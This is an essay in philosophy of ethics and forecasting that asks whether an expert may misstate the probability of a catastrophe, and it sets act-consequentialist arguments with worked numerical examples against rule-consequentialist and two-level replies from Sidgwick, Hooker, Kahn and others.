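# Consequentialist arguments for misreporting the probability of catastrophe, and the rule-based replies

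## What misreporting a probability of catastrophe means

People who study volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence often estimate the probability of the worst outcome. Governments and households use these estimates to decide whether to evacuate a town, fund a vaccine or restrict a technology. A speaker who can guess how the audience will react can therefore choose between reporting the probability they believe and reporting the one that would lead to the better decision. Whether it could ever be right to report the second is an old question about honesty. It is hardest for consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences.

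A person's *credence* in an event is the probability they privately assign to it. Their *stated probability* is the number they give to others. *Misreporting* is stating a probability above or below one's credence in order to change what the audience does.

Misreporting can mean overstating a probability or understating it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider policymakers who will heed a threat to a billion lives only if its probability is above a "noticeability threshold" of, say, 1%. A forecaster whose credence is below that threshold has a motive to overstate. An official who fears panic has a motive to understate, and might report a 2% chance of an eruption despite a credence of 10% because a stampede out of town would itself kill people.

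### Lies, errors, silences and selected truths

Most misreporting is lying in the ordinary philosophical sense. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. Someone who says "I put it at 30%" with a credence of 10% normally does all three. One exception is a speaker who knows that the audience divides every activist's number by three, and says 30% so that the audience will settle on 10%. The traditional definition does not count this as lying, because the speaker is trying to bring the audience to a belief the speaker shares. It is still misreporting, because the speaker states a probability that differs from their credence in order to move the audience.

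Misreporting differs from honest error. A speaker who believes 30% and says 30% has reported their belief accurately, even if the evidence supports 1%. Conversely, a lie can turn out to be true, as in Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the same encyclopedia entry discusses. A prisoner tells his captors that the comrade they want is in a cemetery, believing he is elsewhere. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner still lied. Similarly, a speaker with a credence of 10% who says 30% has misreported, even if 30% would have been the better estimate.

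An outsider cannot identify a misreported probability by its distance from other people's estimates, because sincere estimates also differ widely. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert answered 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

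Vague wording is harder to classify as misreporting. An adviser who speaks of "a serious possibility" gives no number to compare with their credence, though they may well have chosen the phrase for its effect. Such language is common. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that quantitative estimates are still the exception in geopolitics.

Someone who keeps their probability estimate to themselves is not misreporting it, because they have made no statement. Some writers, however, count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying, and people who warn about AI disagree about how much they may leave out.

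The last practice close to misreporting a probability is choosing which true facts to stress. Philosophers call a true statement meant to mislead a *palter*. In a stock example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but omits that she went on a date with him the night before. An official who describes two near misses but omits fifty years without incident misleads about risk in the same way. Sissela Bok's broader definition of lying, which includes any stated message meant to deceive, would cover both Mary and the official. But neither has stated a false probability, and a listener who later learns the omitted facts can correct the impression without guessing what probability the speaker privately believes.

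All of this assumes that the speaker has a credence definite enough to misreport. Someone who believes only that the probability is between 5% and 20% can say 20% without disbelieving it, and the definition doesn't make clear whether that is misreporting.

### How forecasters score a probability

For ordinary events there is a well-tested check on stated probabilities. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use a version that doubles every figure.) Take a forecaster whose credence is 10%:

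| Stated probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens | Average score the forecaster should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0964 |

The last column averages the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own credence. For the 30% row that is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13. In general, with credence *p* and stated probability *s*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*s* − *p*)². The forecaster's statement affects only the second term, which is zero only when *s* equals *p*, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

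Some scoring schemes reward forecasters for misreporting their credences. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that on some platforms, a forecaster with a credence of 1% could get the best expected score by entering 100%. This problem arises on questions that can resolve early in only one direction, such as whether a leader will leave office by a given date.

Even a proper scoring rule needs repetition to reliably favor the honest forecaster. On a single question, a forecaster who says 30% scores better than one who says 10% whenever the event happens. Over many similar questions, the scores in the table put the honest forecaster, who says 10%, ahead as long as fewer than one event in five occurs. If 100 independent events each have a 10% chance, fewer than 20 occur about 99.8% of the time.

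### Why forecasts of catastrophe go unscored

If humans go extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts. This biases the record toward low forecasts, because anyone alive to check the table would be using its "does not happen" column, where 2% scores better than 10% and 10% better than 30%, whatever the true risk was.

If a catastrophe would leave survivors, forecasts of its probability can in principle be scored. But when the deadline is distant, the score arrives long after the decisions it might have informed, and a single outcome carries little information. Suppose the catastrophe has not happened by 2100. That outcome was 90% likely if the true probability of catastrophe was 10%, and 70% likely if it was 30%. An observer who began evenly split between the two figures would now favour 10% by about 56 to 44. The outcome neither confirms nor refutes the 10% forecast, and it counts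 only slightly against the 30% forecast.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise another difficulty in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does so unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second under the Brier score. Much of that number comes from having the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone makes in a career. A forecaster's ordinary record would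 therefore hardly reveal a habit of rounding tiny risks up to 1%.

One of two substitutes for a real score is to trust the long-range forecasts of people whose short-range forecasts have proved accurate. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and forecasters had thought some of those outcomes very unlikely. Superforecasters, for example, had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. It reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. More questions resolve in 2030, but for now a good record on near-term questions does little to show whose estimate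 of extinction to believe.

The other substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, in which separate teams of skilled forecasters try to predict the median of each other's answers. Feedback then takes days instead of decades. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks, in which reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary proper scoring did. Unlike the question of extinction, though, those tasks had answers that could be checked. The 2022 tournament also asked people to predict one another. The superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who did it worst put it at 7%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes this gap as a sign that people who understand their opponents' arguments choose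 lower figures. That may be right, but it may also be that people near the middle of a crowd find the crowd easier to predict.

Reciprocal scoring is vulnerable to misreporting. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the method works only if each team assumes the other is "playing a purely epistemic game". If a team suspects that the other is inflating its numbers, it scores best by predicting the inflated numbers.

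People disagree about how much all this discredits the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction risk from AI should not guide policy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stated probabilities at least let others track who forecasts AI progress well. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related complaint about the theory behind some of the highest numbers, which it calls "functionally unfalsifiable" if the theory makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. Both sides could agree on a narrower point about honesty: someone who habitually said 30% while believing 10% would be found out within a season or two if they were forecasting the weather, but not if they were forecasting the end of the world.

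### An estimate is not a decision

A probability measures how likely something is. What to do about it also depends on the stakes and the cost of a precaution. The *decision threshold* is the probability at which an audience judges a precaution worth taking. If a precaution would reliably prevent a loss twenty times as large as its cost, taking it is worthwhile on average when the probability of the loss exceeds 5%. Someone more averse to disaster may set a lower threshold.

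A cautious person can act on a 5% risk without calling it 50%. People do this whenever they insure a house that they expect not to burn down. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* gives a similar example, in which a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 50% chance of saving 150, because the first saves 100 lives on average and the second saves 75.

The distinction is easy to miss when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Some scholars hold that the scoring of forecasts should penalise underestimating an extinction risk more heavily than overestimating it, because underestimating is so much more dangerous. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would keep the scoring neutral and have policymakers account for the asymmetry when they use the unbiased forecast to choose what to do. A speaker who misreports has in effect adjusted the estimate for the asymmetry without telling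 the people who make the decision.

### Three kinds of consequentialism

*Act consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* traces it to the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick also held that some acts may be right only if they are kept secret, an idea known as esoteric morality. Under act consequentialism, reporting a false probability is judged by its consequences, like any other act.

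*Rule consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. On this view, a speaker tempted to say 30% would have to ask what would happen if people generally accepted a rule permitting such statements. The good this one statement might do would not be enough to make it right.

*Two-level consequentialism* is the view that people should normally follow firm rules, and weigh consequences mainly when choosing those rules. In the best-known version, R. M. Hare distinguished an "intuitive" level of thinking, for daily use, from a "critical" level, for choosing the principles to live by, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains. Two-level consequentialism differs from rule consequentialism over what makes an act wrong. A two-level theorist can accept that a particular lie had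 the best consequences, and was right in that sense, but still hold that the speaker should have been the kind of person who would not tell it.

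## The act-consequentialist case for stating a false number

Because act consequentialists judge a false probability only by its consequences, they have no separate rule against stating one. Nobody can foresee exactly what a statement about catastrophe will lead to, so they have to compare expected consequences: the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the speaker's credence in each. The argument for misreporting then needs five premises:

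1. An act is right if and only if no available alternative has better expected consequences.
2. Stating a probability is an act, and its falsity counts against it only through its effects.
3. Some false number would lead the audience to a better decision than the true number would.
4. No honest course, such as keeping quiet or arguing for the precaution on other grounds, would do as well.
5. The side effects of the false number, including lost trust and imitation by others, would do less harm than the better decision does good.

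If all five premises hold, the speaker ought to state the false number, and telling the truth would be wrong. People who think a lie wrongs its hearer whatever it achieves will deny that falsity matters only through its effects. Act consequentialists cannot deny this, so to defend honesty they have to dispute one of the last three premises, which are all claims about how people would behave.

### A worked example

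Suppose a disaster would kill 1,000,000 people. A regulator can impose a safety measure that removes 30% of the risk but does harm equivalent to 10,000 deaths. An expert's credence in the disaster is 10%, so without the measure the expert expects 100,000 deaths on average. The measure would cut the probability to 7% and the average to 70,000, saving 30,000 lives, or 20,000 after subtracting that harm.

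At probability *p*, the measure saves 0.3 × *p* × 1,000,000 lives in expectation, or 300,000*p*. It does more good than harm when this exceeds 10,000, that is, when *p* is above about 3.3%.

The regulator, however, counts only a sixth of the harm, perhaps because five out of six victims would live abroad. Economists' models of climate treaties assume a similar gap between the harm to one country and the harm to all. By the regulator's count, the measure saves only 50,000*p* lives, so the regulator acts only if the probability reaches 20%. If the expert says 10%, the regulator does nothing. If the expert says 20% and the regulator believes it, the measure goes ahead and saves 20,000 lives on average.

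Despite that average, the lie would usually appear afterwards to have saved no one. By the expert's own estimate, there is a 90% chance that no disaster is coming and the measure achieves nothing, a 7% chance that the disaster happens anyway, and a 3% chance that the measure prevents a million deaths, though nobody may ever know that it did.

### When a false number can gain anything

The expert gains by lying because the expert and the regulator value the measure differently. If the regulator instead counted every death, as the expert does, and believed whatever the expert said, the regulator would choose whatever is best at the stated probability. The expert wants whatever is best at 10%, so no other number can do better than saying 10%. The same reasoning applies when the regulator is deciding how much to spend rather than whether to adopt the measure.

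A false number can therefore help only if, by the speaker's lights, the audience has the wrong threshold, the wrong prior belief or the wrong amount of trust in the speaker. Even then it often gains nothing. Here is what saying 20% achieves, compared with the truth, when the regulator acts at 20% and the measure is worthwhile above 3.3%:

| Expert's credence | Does the truth trigger the measure? | Average net lives saved by saying 20% instead |
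|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | −4,000 |
| 5% | No | 5,000 |
| 10% | No | 20,000 |
| 15% | No | 35,000 |
| 25% | Yes | 0 |

The lie improves the expected outcome only when the expert's credence falls between the two thresholds. Below 3.3%, the lie brings about a measure that the expert should oppose, and from 20% upwards, stating the true number is enough to get the measure adopted.

The case is different when the regulator has a mistaken prior belief or misplaced distrust of the expert. Suppose a regulator counts every death, and so acts at 3.3%, but starts with a credence of 1% and gives the expert's number a weight of only one fifth. If the expert truthfully reports 10%, the regulator moves to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% and does nothing. If the expert reports 13%, the regulator moves to 3.4% and acts. The exaggeration brings the regulator's belief closer to the expert's than the truth would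 have. But the regulator may have had good evidence for starting at 1%. If so, the expert ought to hear that evidence and perhaps lower the 10%, whereas exaggerating just overrides it.

Some philosophers of science defend falsehoods that improve an audience's beliefs overall. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Kelsall rejects this position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*. *Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre 2025) gives the fullest recent defence and discusses the satellite images of the "hole" in the ozone layer. The images used a single colour for wide ranges of measurements, which made a thinning look like a gap with sharp edges. People who took the hole literally were wrong about its shape but right that the layer was badly depleted.

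Lepoutre defends such falsehoods mainly where the issue is complex and pressing, the public is uninformed, and influential media spread misunderstanding. The expert should also judge urgency by the audience's values. Telling the distrustful regulator 13% might meet these conditions, but telling the regulator who counts a sixth of the harm 20% would not, because it makes that regulator's belief about the probability less accurate to serve the expert's values.

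### Reasons to understate

The same reasoning can favour a number that is too low. Suppose the only available measure is a complete shutdown, which removes 40% of the risk but does as much harm as 50,000 deaths. At a credence of 10%, the shutdown saves 40,000 lives on average, so it does more harm than good. It would be worthwhile only above 12.5%. If a frightened government would order the shutdown at 5%, reporting 2% instead of 10% prevents it and saves the equivalent of 10,000 lives on average.

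Some audiences stop listening when a number sounds absurd. If the regulator in the original example dismisses anyone who says more than 30% as a crank, an expert with a credence of 40% will be dismissed for reporting it. Saying 20% secures a measure that, at 40%, saves a net 110,000 lives. Peter Singer argues similarly, in a passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, that if advocating a very demanding morality has worse results than advocating a milder one, we ought to advocate the milder one. The climate science blog RealClimate discusses whether scientists in its own field avoid the most alarming cases to keep people engaged, and calls this "the consequentialist problem". The philosopher David M. Frank argues that economists who play down catastrophic climate risks when advising governments probably breach a duty to state uncertainty honestly.

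Fear of panic is a more familiar motive. Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that most people would not hesitate to lie to an invalid if the truth might cause a dangerous shock. Doctors once routinely acted on this reasoning. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would not tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, a fear Moore calls unsubstantiated. An official who expects the public to panic may be just as mistaken.

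A warning can also encourage others to build the dangerous technology. Suppose an expert's honest estimate of 10% convinces rival states that the technology is powerful enough to race for, and the race raises the probability of disaster to 14%. Even if the same warning persuades the regulator to adopt the original measure, the risk falls only to 9.8%. That saves 2,000 lives compared with the original 10%, but loses 10,000.

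In most of these cases the speaker could say nothing. An expert who publishes no number avoids lying and doesn't trigger a shutdown or a race. Understating the probability is therefore better than silence mainly when someone has asked for a figure and would take a refusal as bad news.

### Sidgwick's esoteric morality

Sidgwick thought utilitarians could object to falsehood because it misleads particular people and because it weakens people's confidence in one another's assertions. His example of a lie to which neither objection applies is a false answer to someone who asks how you voted in a secret ballot. The questioner has no right to know, and general distrust of such answers would only make the ballot more secret. A utilitarian could want everybody to follow a rule permitting this lie.

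The expert who says 20% cannot want experts to inflate their numbers whenever it helps, because regulators who knew of the practice would stop acting on the numbers. The expert therefore needs an exception that only a few people use. Sidgwick thought such exceptions possible, and compared them to a single traveller safely crossing a bridge that a marching army might break. But he attached two conditions. The speaker must know that people in general do not accept the principle behind the lie, and must have "a reasoned conviction" that telling it will not lead them to accept the principle to any important extent.

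From there Sidgwick reached his esoteric morality, which holds that some acts are right only if done in secret, and that some of these should not be recommended even to a friend. He added that it would be better to keep this doctrine secret as well. He also reported, without endorsing it, an opinion held by respectable people that comes very close to permitting a false probability. On this view, a speaker may use "fictitious premises" to lead a hearer to a true and important conclusion that the hearer would not otherwise reach.

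He wrote that cases in which a sincere utilitarian could justify a private exception "must certainly be rare", and that concealment would usually damage the speaker's own habits of truthfulness.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it seems to let an enlightened few manage everyone else. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. In one of their cases, a soldier with two small children faces life imprisonment for desertion, but almost nobody knows of the offence. His general quietly moves him to duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so the general's act is right only if it stays secret. In a more notorious case, they accept that a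 surgeon would act rightly in killing one patient and using the organs to save four, if the killing would go undetected. They still think doctors should be told, even in private, that they must never consider it.

John Rawls and Bernard Gert held that a moral principle must be one that everybody could openly acknowledge. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that this settles by definition whether an act can be right only when hidden, which needs an argument. Under the weaker test they keep, you must be willing to accept someone else doing the same in a relevantly similar situation, including its secrecy. They also challenge Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist who condemns esoteric morality but allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster. Preventing one disaster may take an act that would cause another if people heard about it, so Hooker's exception could require secrecy. Hooker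 replies in *Publicity in morality* (2010), and Cholbi develops a separate objection in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020).

Even so, de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe consequentialists should usually be open. A society works better when people share a moral code, and they have to teach it to children in public. Open discussion exposes mistakes, while elites easily persuade themselves that what benefits them benefits everyone. Most people also prefer not to be deceived, which some utilitarians count as a reason in itself. These considerations apply to an expert who misreports a probability, because the expert has decided alone what a regulator should do and has hidden the figure that anyone would need to check that decision.

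Such views are harder to act on once others know the expert holds them. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, points out that if people know someone is a utilitarian, they can work out when that person will secretly break a rule. In the running example, a regulator who knows that the expert favours the measure above 3.3%, and would lie to get it, learns nothing from "20%" except that the expert's credence exceeds 3.3%. The expert therefore has to hide their moral theory as well as their true credence. Singer himself has drawn such suspicion. After debating him, the economist Bryan Caplan read the 2010 paper and concluded, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, that Singer's public target of giving 10% of income deliberately understated what utilitarianism demands.

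### Exaggerating principles about climate change

Esoteric morality has recently been applied to climate ethics. One person's Sunday drive seems to make no difference to the harm from climate change, so an act consequentialist apparently has no objection to it, even though millions of such drives together do great harm. Philosophers call this the problem of inconsequentialism. In *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, Voiron and Puumala (2025) argue that consequentialists ought to respond by influencing what others believe about their duties.

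They suggest three ways of doing it. A consequentialist can promote a "faux" principle, for example that temperance is valuable in itself, while privately valuing it only for its results. They can exaggerate a principle they do hold. Or they can refrain from criticising other people's mistaken but useful principles. All of this concerns moral principles, and Voiron and Puumala do not discuss stating false probabilities. Their answers to five objections still help to test the case for doing so:

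| Objection | Voiron and Puumala's answer | Applied to the false 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: people already suspect that their own emissions make no difference. | Only the speaker's motive has to stay secret, and nobody can tell a faux principle from a sincere one. | Works for a forecast that nobody can score, unless emails or private advice contain the real number. |
| Publicity: those whom a principle guides should be able to see its justification. | The requirement mainly concerns state coercion and basic justice, and consequentialists can reject it. A secret practice can also have a public justification, as intelligence agencies do. | Weaker, because the regulator would use the number to coerce people. |
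| Ineffectiveness: the climate needs structural change. | Personal changes are necessary though insufficient. They could cut the average French carbon footprint of 10.8 tonnes by 2.8. | Depends on whether the measure works and the regulator believes the number. |
| Demandingness: people would make sacrifices that morality does not require, perhaps for nothing. | The stakes can justify the risk, and only luxury emissions should be a target. | The calculation includes the measure's cost but ignores who pays it. |
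| Redundancy: cleaner air and animal welfare are already reasons to cut emissions. | Those reasons disappear if the side benefits do, and some face the same collective problem. | The expert may have other honest arguments for the measure. |

Voiron and Puumala rule out all deception about facts, and they exclude researchers from practising even deception about moral matters, because a loss of trust in science would have dire consequences. One of their own examples comes close to factual deception. They suggest telling the public that the average American's emissions cause the death or great suffering of two future people, while accepting that the harm is spread across many emitters and many victims. A listener could easily take that as a factual claim about causation.

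A stated probability falls on the factual side of their line because it is a report of how likely the speaker thinks an event is. Their paper therefore does not permit the expert to say 20%. But the ban rests entirely on the harm that factual deception does to trust. An act consequentialist who was confident that a particular lie would do little harm to trust would have no other reason to obey the ban.

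### What the speaker would have to know

The expert in the running example knows things a real expert rarely would, including the regulator's threshold. Suppose instead that the expert knows only that the threshold is between 0% and 40%, with every value equally likely. Saying 20% rather than 10% then changes the decision only if the threshold is between those two numbers, a one in four chance, so the expected gain falls from 20,000 lives to 5,000. Saying 40% would raise it to 15,000, so an expert who is unsure of the threshold has a reason to exaggerate more.

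Whether the expert should lie also depends on the reason for the threshold. The regulator might demand 20% because it fails to count foreign deaths, or because the measure would cost the equivalent of 60,000 lives, which the expert has overlooked. Both explanations produce a threshold of exactly 20%. If the cost is 60,000, the measure loses a net 30,000 lives on average at a credence of 10%. If the regulator is mistaken, the measure gains 20,000. The expert should therefore lie only if more than 60% sure that the mistake is the regulator's.

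Other people hear the number too. Suppose a second agency, which counts every death, is considering shelters that would save 300,000 of the million victims and cost the equivalent of 36,000 lives. The shelters are worth building if the risk is above 12%. If the expert tells the truth, the agency does not build them. If the expert says 20% and the regulator's measure goes ahead, the agency puts the remaining risk at 14% and builds them, although the expert puts it at 7%. On the expert's estimate, the shelters then save 21,000 lives at a cost of 36,000. This net loss of 15,000 offsets most of the 20,000 lives the lie was meant to save, and another mistake of that size would make the lie harmful overall.

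The expert may also not be impartial. Sidgwick thought that when a group relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience and not for the good of the community. An expert on a disaster may gain funding, attention or vindication when others take that disaster seriously, and an official who plays it down may be sparing a ministry embarrassment. These interests can matter even if the expert and the official are sincere, because the calculation contains several quantities that nobody can measure well, and a small bias in each could make a loss look like a gain.

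### Arguing about the threshold openly

The expert in the original example has an obvious honest alternative, which is to say that the probability is 10%, that the measure is worthwhile above 3.3% if every death counts, and that the regulator's 20% threshold comes from leaving out five sixths of the victims. The regulator can then reply that the measure costs more than the expert thinks. If the expert's argument succeeds, it also corrects the regulator's threshold for later decisions, which a false number would not do.

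An act consequentialist would still compare the odds. Suppose success would save 20,000 lives, and open argument has a 60% chance of success while the lie has a 90% chance. Open argument then saves 12,000 lives in expectation and the lie saves 18,000, a difference of 6,000. But if there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the lie, it loses this advantage once exposure would lead to more than 60,000 deaths, for instance because people ignore a later warning. A loss that large is plausible when the expert warns about disasters that kill a million people.

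Honest argument is least effective when the regulator has no legal power to act on it. If the regulator may count only domestic deaths, the expert has to persuade a legislature to change the law, which may take too long to avert the danger. Saying 20% would get the measure adopted now, by tricking the regulator into doing something the law does not permit at the expert's real estimate. Public debate can also fail when time is short and hostile media distort whatever an expert says. But hostile media also look for mistakes, and Lepoutre concedes that a falsehood may be most likely to come out in the conditions where it seems most necessary.

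## Replies from rule consequentialism and two-level consequentialism

The case against the expert's lie has so far depended on details such as the chance of exposure, the reason for the regulator's threshold and who else is listening. If these details were different, the lie could have better results than honesty. Many consequentialists think people should not decide whether to lie by weighing such details in each case. They think the expert should ask which rules or habits of honesty have the best results overall, and then keep to those even when a particular lie looks beneficial.

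### Hooker's rule against lying

Brad Hooker sets out a leading version of rule consequentialism in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*. On his view, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would produce the most expected well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it.

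People who internalise a rule become disposed to follow it, to feel guilty if they break it and to blame others who do. Hooker therefore counts the effort of teaching a rule and its effect on how far people can rely on one another, as well as the acts it leads to. He considers teaching the code to new generations, so that the effort of talking adults out of their prejudices does not count against a better code. He also assumes that a few people will reject the code, since otherwise it would need no rules for dealing with liars and thieves.

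He argues that the best code includes a simple rule against lying. An act consequentialist will ask why the rule should not be "don't lie unless lying does more good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, which Hooker also wrote, answers that people would too easily persuade themselves that an exception applied, and that others would then stop relying on them. Teaching complicated rules also reduces well-being more than teaching simple ones. If teaching a simple code reduces well-being by 1 unit and teaching a complicated one reduces it by 7, the simple code is better even if the complicated one would otherwise do 5 units more good.

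The running example shows how an exception could affect warnings. Suppose experts assess many separate hazards like this one, and their credences are 5%, 10%, 15% and 25% equally often. The measure is worthwhile in all four cases, but regulators adopt it only if the reported credence is at least 20%. An expert who lies reports 25%, to match the experts whose credence is 25%.

| What experts do | When regulators adopt the measure | Average net lives saved per hazard |
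|---|---|---|
| All state their credences | Only when the credence is 25% | 16,250 |
| All lie when it helps, and regulators do not know | Always | 31,250 |
| All lie when it helps, and regulators know | Never | 0 |

In the last row, regulators know that a report of 25% could come from any of the four kinds of expert, whose average credence is 13.75%. Because that is below 20%, they do nothing, even when the expert's credence really is 25%. An act consequentialist who lies hopes for the outcome in the middle row. Hooker's theory excludes that row from the comparison, because experts could hardly keep a rule secret from regulators if nearly everyone had internalised it.

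### The exception for disasters

Critics accuse rule consequentialists of *rule worship*, or sticking to a rule even when the result is obviously disastrous. Hooker replies that the best code includes a rule requiring people to break other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. Under this rule, you should take someone's car without permission if that is the only way to reach a nuclear power plant in time to shut it down.

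This exception hardly matters for most lies, because they have nothing to do with disasters, but the expert is warning about an event that would kill a million people. The exception can also apply when much less is at stake. Hooker lets the standard vary with the rule, so it takes much less to justify breaking a promise than seriously injuring someone. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, discusses a case in which a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. She thinks that, unless something makes the lie especially bad, John should tell it even if it would spare only one Londoner. The expert's lie would save 20,000 lives on average.

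The exception is even wider for anyone who warns of human extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. A speaker who thought a false number would reduce the risk by even that much could claim to be preventing a disaster.

Hooker limits the exception in two ways. It does not cover lies that would do only a little more good, but this does not exclude a lie that would save 20,000 lives. It also applies only when breaking the rule is necessary, so an expert with a 60% chance of persuading the regulator honestly should try that first. If the attempt failed and there was still time to act, the exception would apply.

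One might also object that the lie doesn't count as preventing a disaster, because saying 20% has only a 3% chance of averting the million deaths, whereas taking the car stops the meltdown. But it would be odd to disregard a 3% chance of saving a million people under a theory that ranks codes by their expected value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the exception in terms of expected value.

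### Kahn's test

Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, complains that Hooker does not explain precisely how the exception fits the rest of his theory. Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, offers an explanation on which an outcome counts as a disaster, for the purpose of breaking a rule, if and only if it would be better to let everyone break the rule to prevent such outcomes than to let no one do so, given that there is no other way to prevent them.

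Kahn uses this test to solve a puzzle about the demon. If we remove the eight million Londoners from the story one at a time, he supposes, at some point the threatened outcome becomes only a "near disaster". The philosopher Richard Arneson asks why, if following a rule into a disaster is irrational, following one into a near disaster is not. Kahn replies that his test gives a principled place to draw the line.

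Under this test, a million deaths might not count as a disaster that would justify the expert in lying about how likely they are. If everyone who warned of a disaster could inflate its probability, the field would have no rule against doing so. Regulators would stop acting on the numbers, and in the example the average saving per hazard would fall from 16,250 lives to none.

A false probability achieves nothing unless the regulator believes it, whereas the rule-breaking in the other cases still works when everyone knows about it. A car will reach the power plant even if its owner knows that people may take cars in an emergency, and the demon demands only that John lie to Harriet, not that she believe him.

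A defender of the lie could propose a narrower exception. Suppose every false report of 25% comes from an expert whose credence is 10%. If no more than a third of all reports of 25% are false, the average credence behind them is at least 20%, so regulators who know about the lies will still act. If one report in five were false, each lie would save a net 20,000 lives and regulators would still heed every honest warning, so Kahn's test would allow an exception like that.

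Rule consequentialists therefore have to argue that experts could not keep to a rule that allows misreporting only when many lives are at stake. This seems likely. The rule clearly forbids lying about a missed deadline, but nearly everyone who warns of a catastrophe sincerely believes that many lives are at stake, and so would think the rule allowed them to lie.

Woollard accepts that the best code should settle what counts as a disaster, but denies that it would draw a sharp line. A rule that allowed people to break a prohibition to save *n* victims, but not to save one fewer, would be hard to learn or take seriously. She expects hard cases in which the act is neither clearly permissible nor clearly forbidden, and in which regret may be more fitting than blame. This picture of morality is realistic, but it makes the exception for disasters easier to abuse, because an expert with a borderline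 case can decide that it falls on the permitted side.

### Why obey the rule this time?

If Kahn's test does exclude the expert's lie, the charge of rule worship applies again. Suppose the expert knows that nobody will discover the lie or copy it, and that it will save 20,000 lives on average. An expert who tells the truth then sacrifices those lives to protect a practice that the lie would not have damaged.

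Some critics call it incoherent to choose rules for their good results and then obey them when breaking them would have better results. Hooker replies with the example of Sue, whose basic moral aim is to act in ways she can defend impartially, rather than to maximise the good. She believes that following impartially justified rules achieves this aim. Even when lying would do more good, she can therefore refuse to lie without acting against any of her aims.

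This shows that Sue is not incoherent, but it gives an act consequentialist no reason to become like her. Hooker's main argument for his theory is that it matches people's firmest moral convictions better than its rivals do, and explains them. It does not obviously do so here. Anyone who agrees with Woollard that John should lie to spare one Londoner may well think the expert should lie to save 20,000 people. But many people also believe that scientists and officials owe the public a special degree of candour, so their convictions may conflict.

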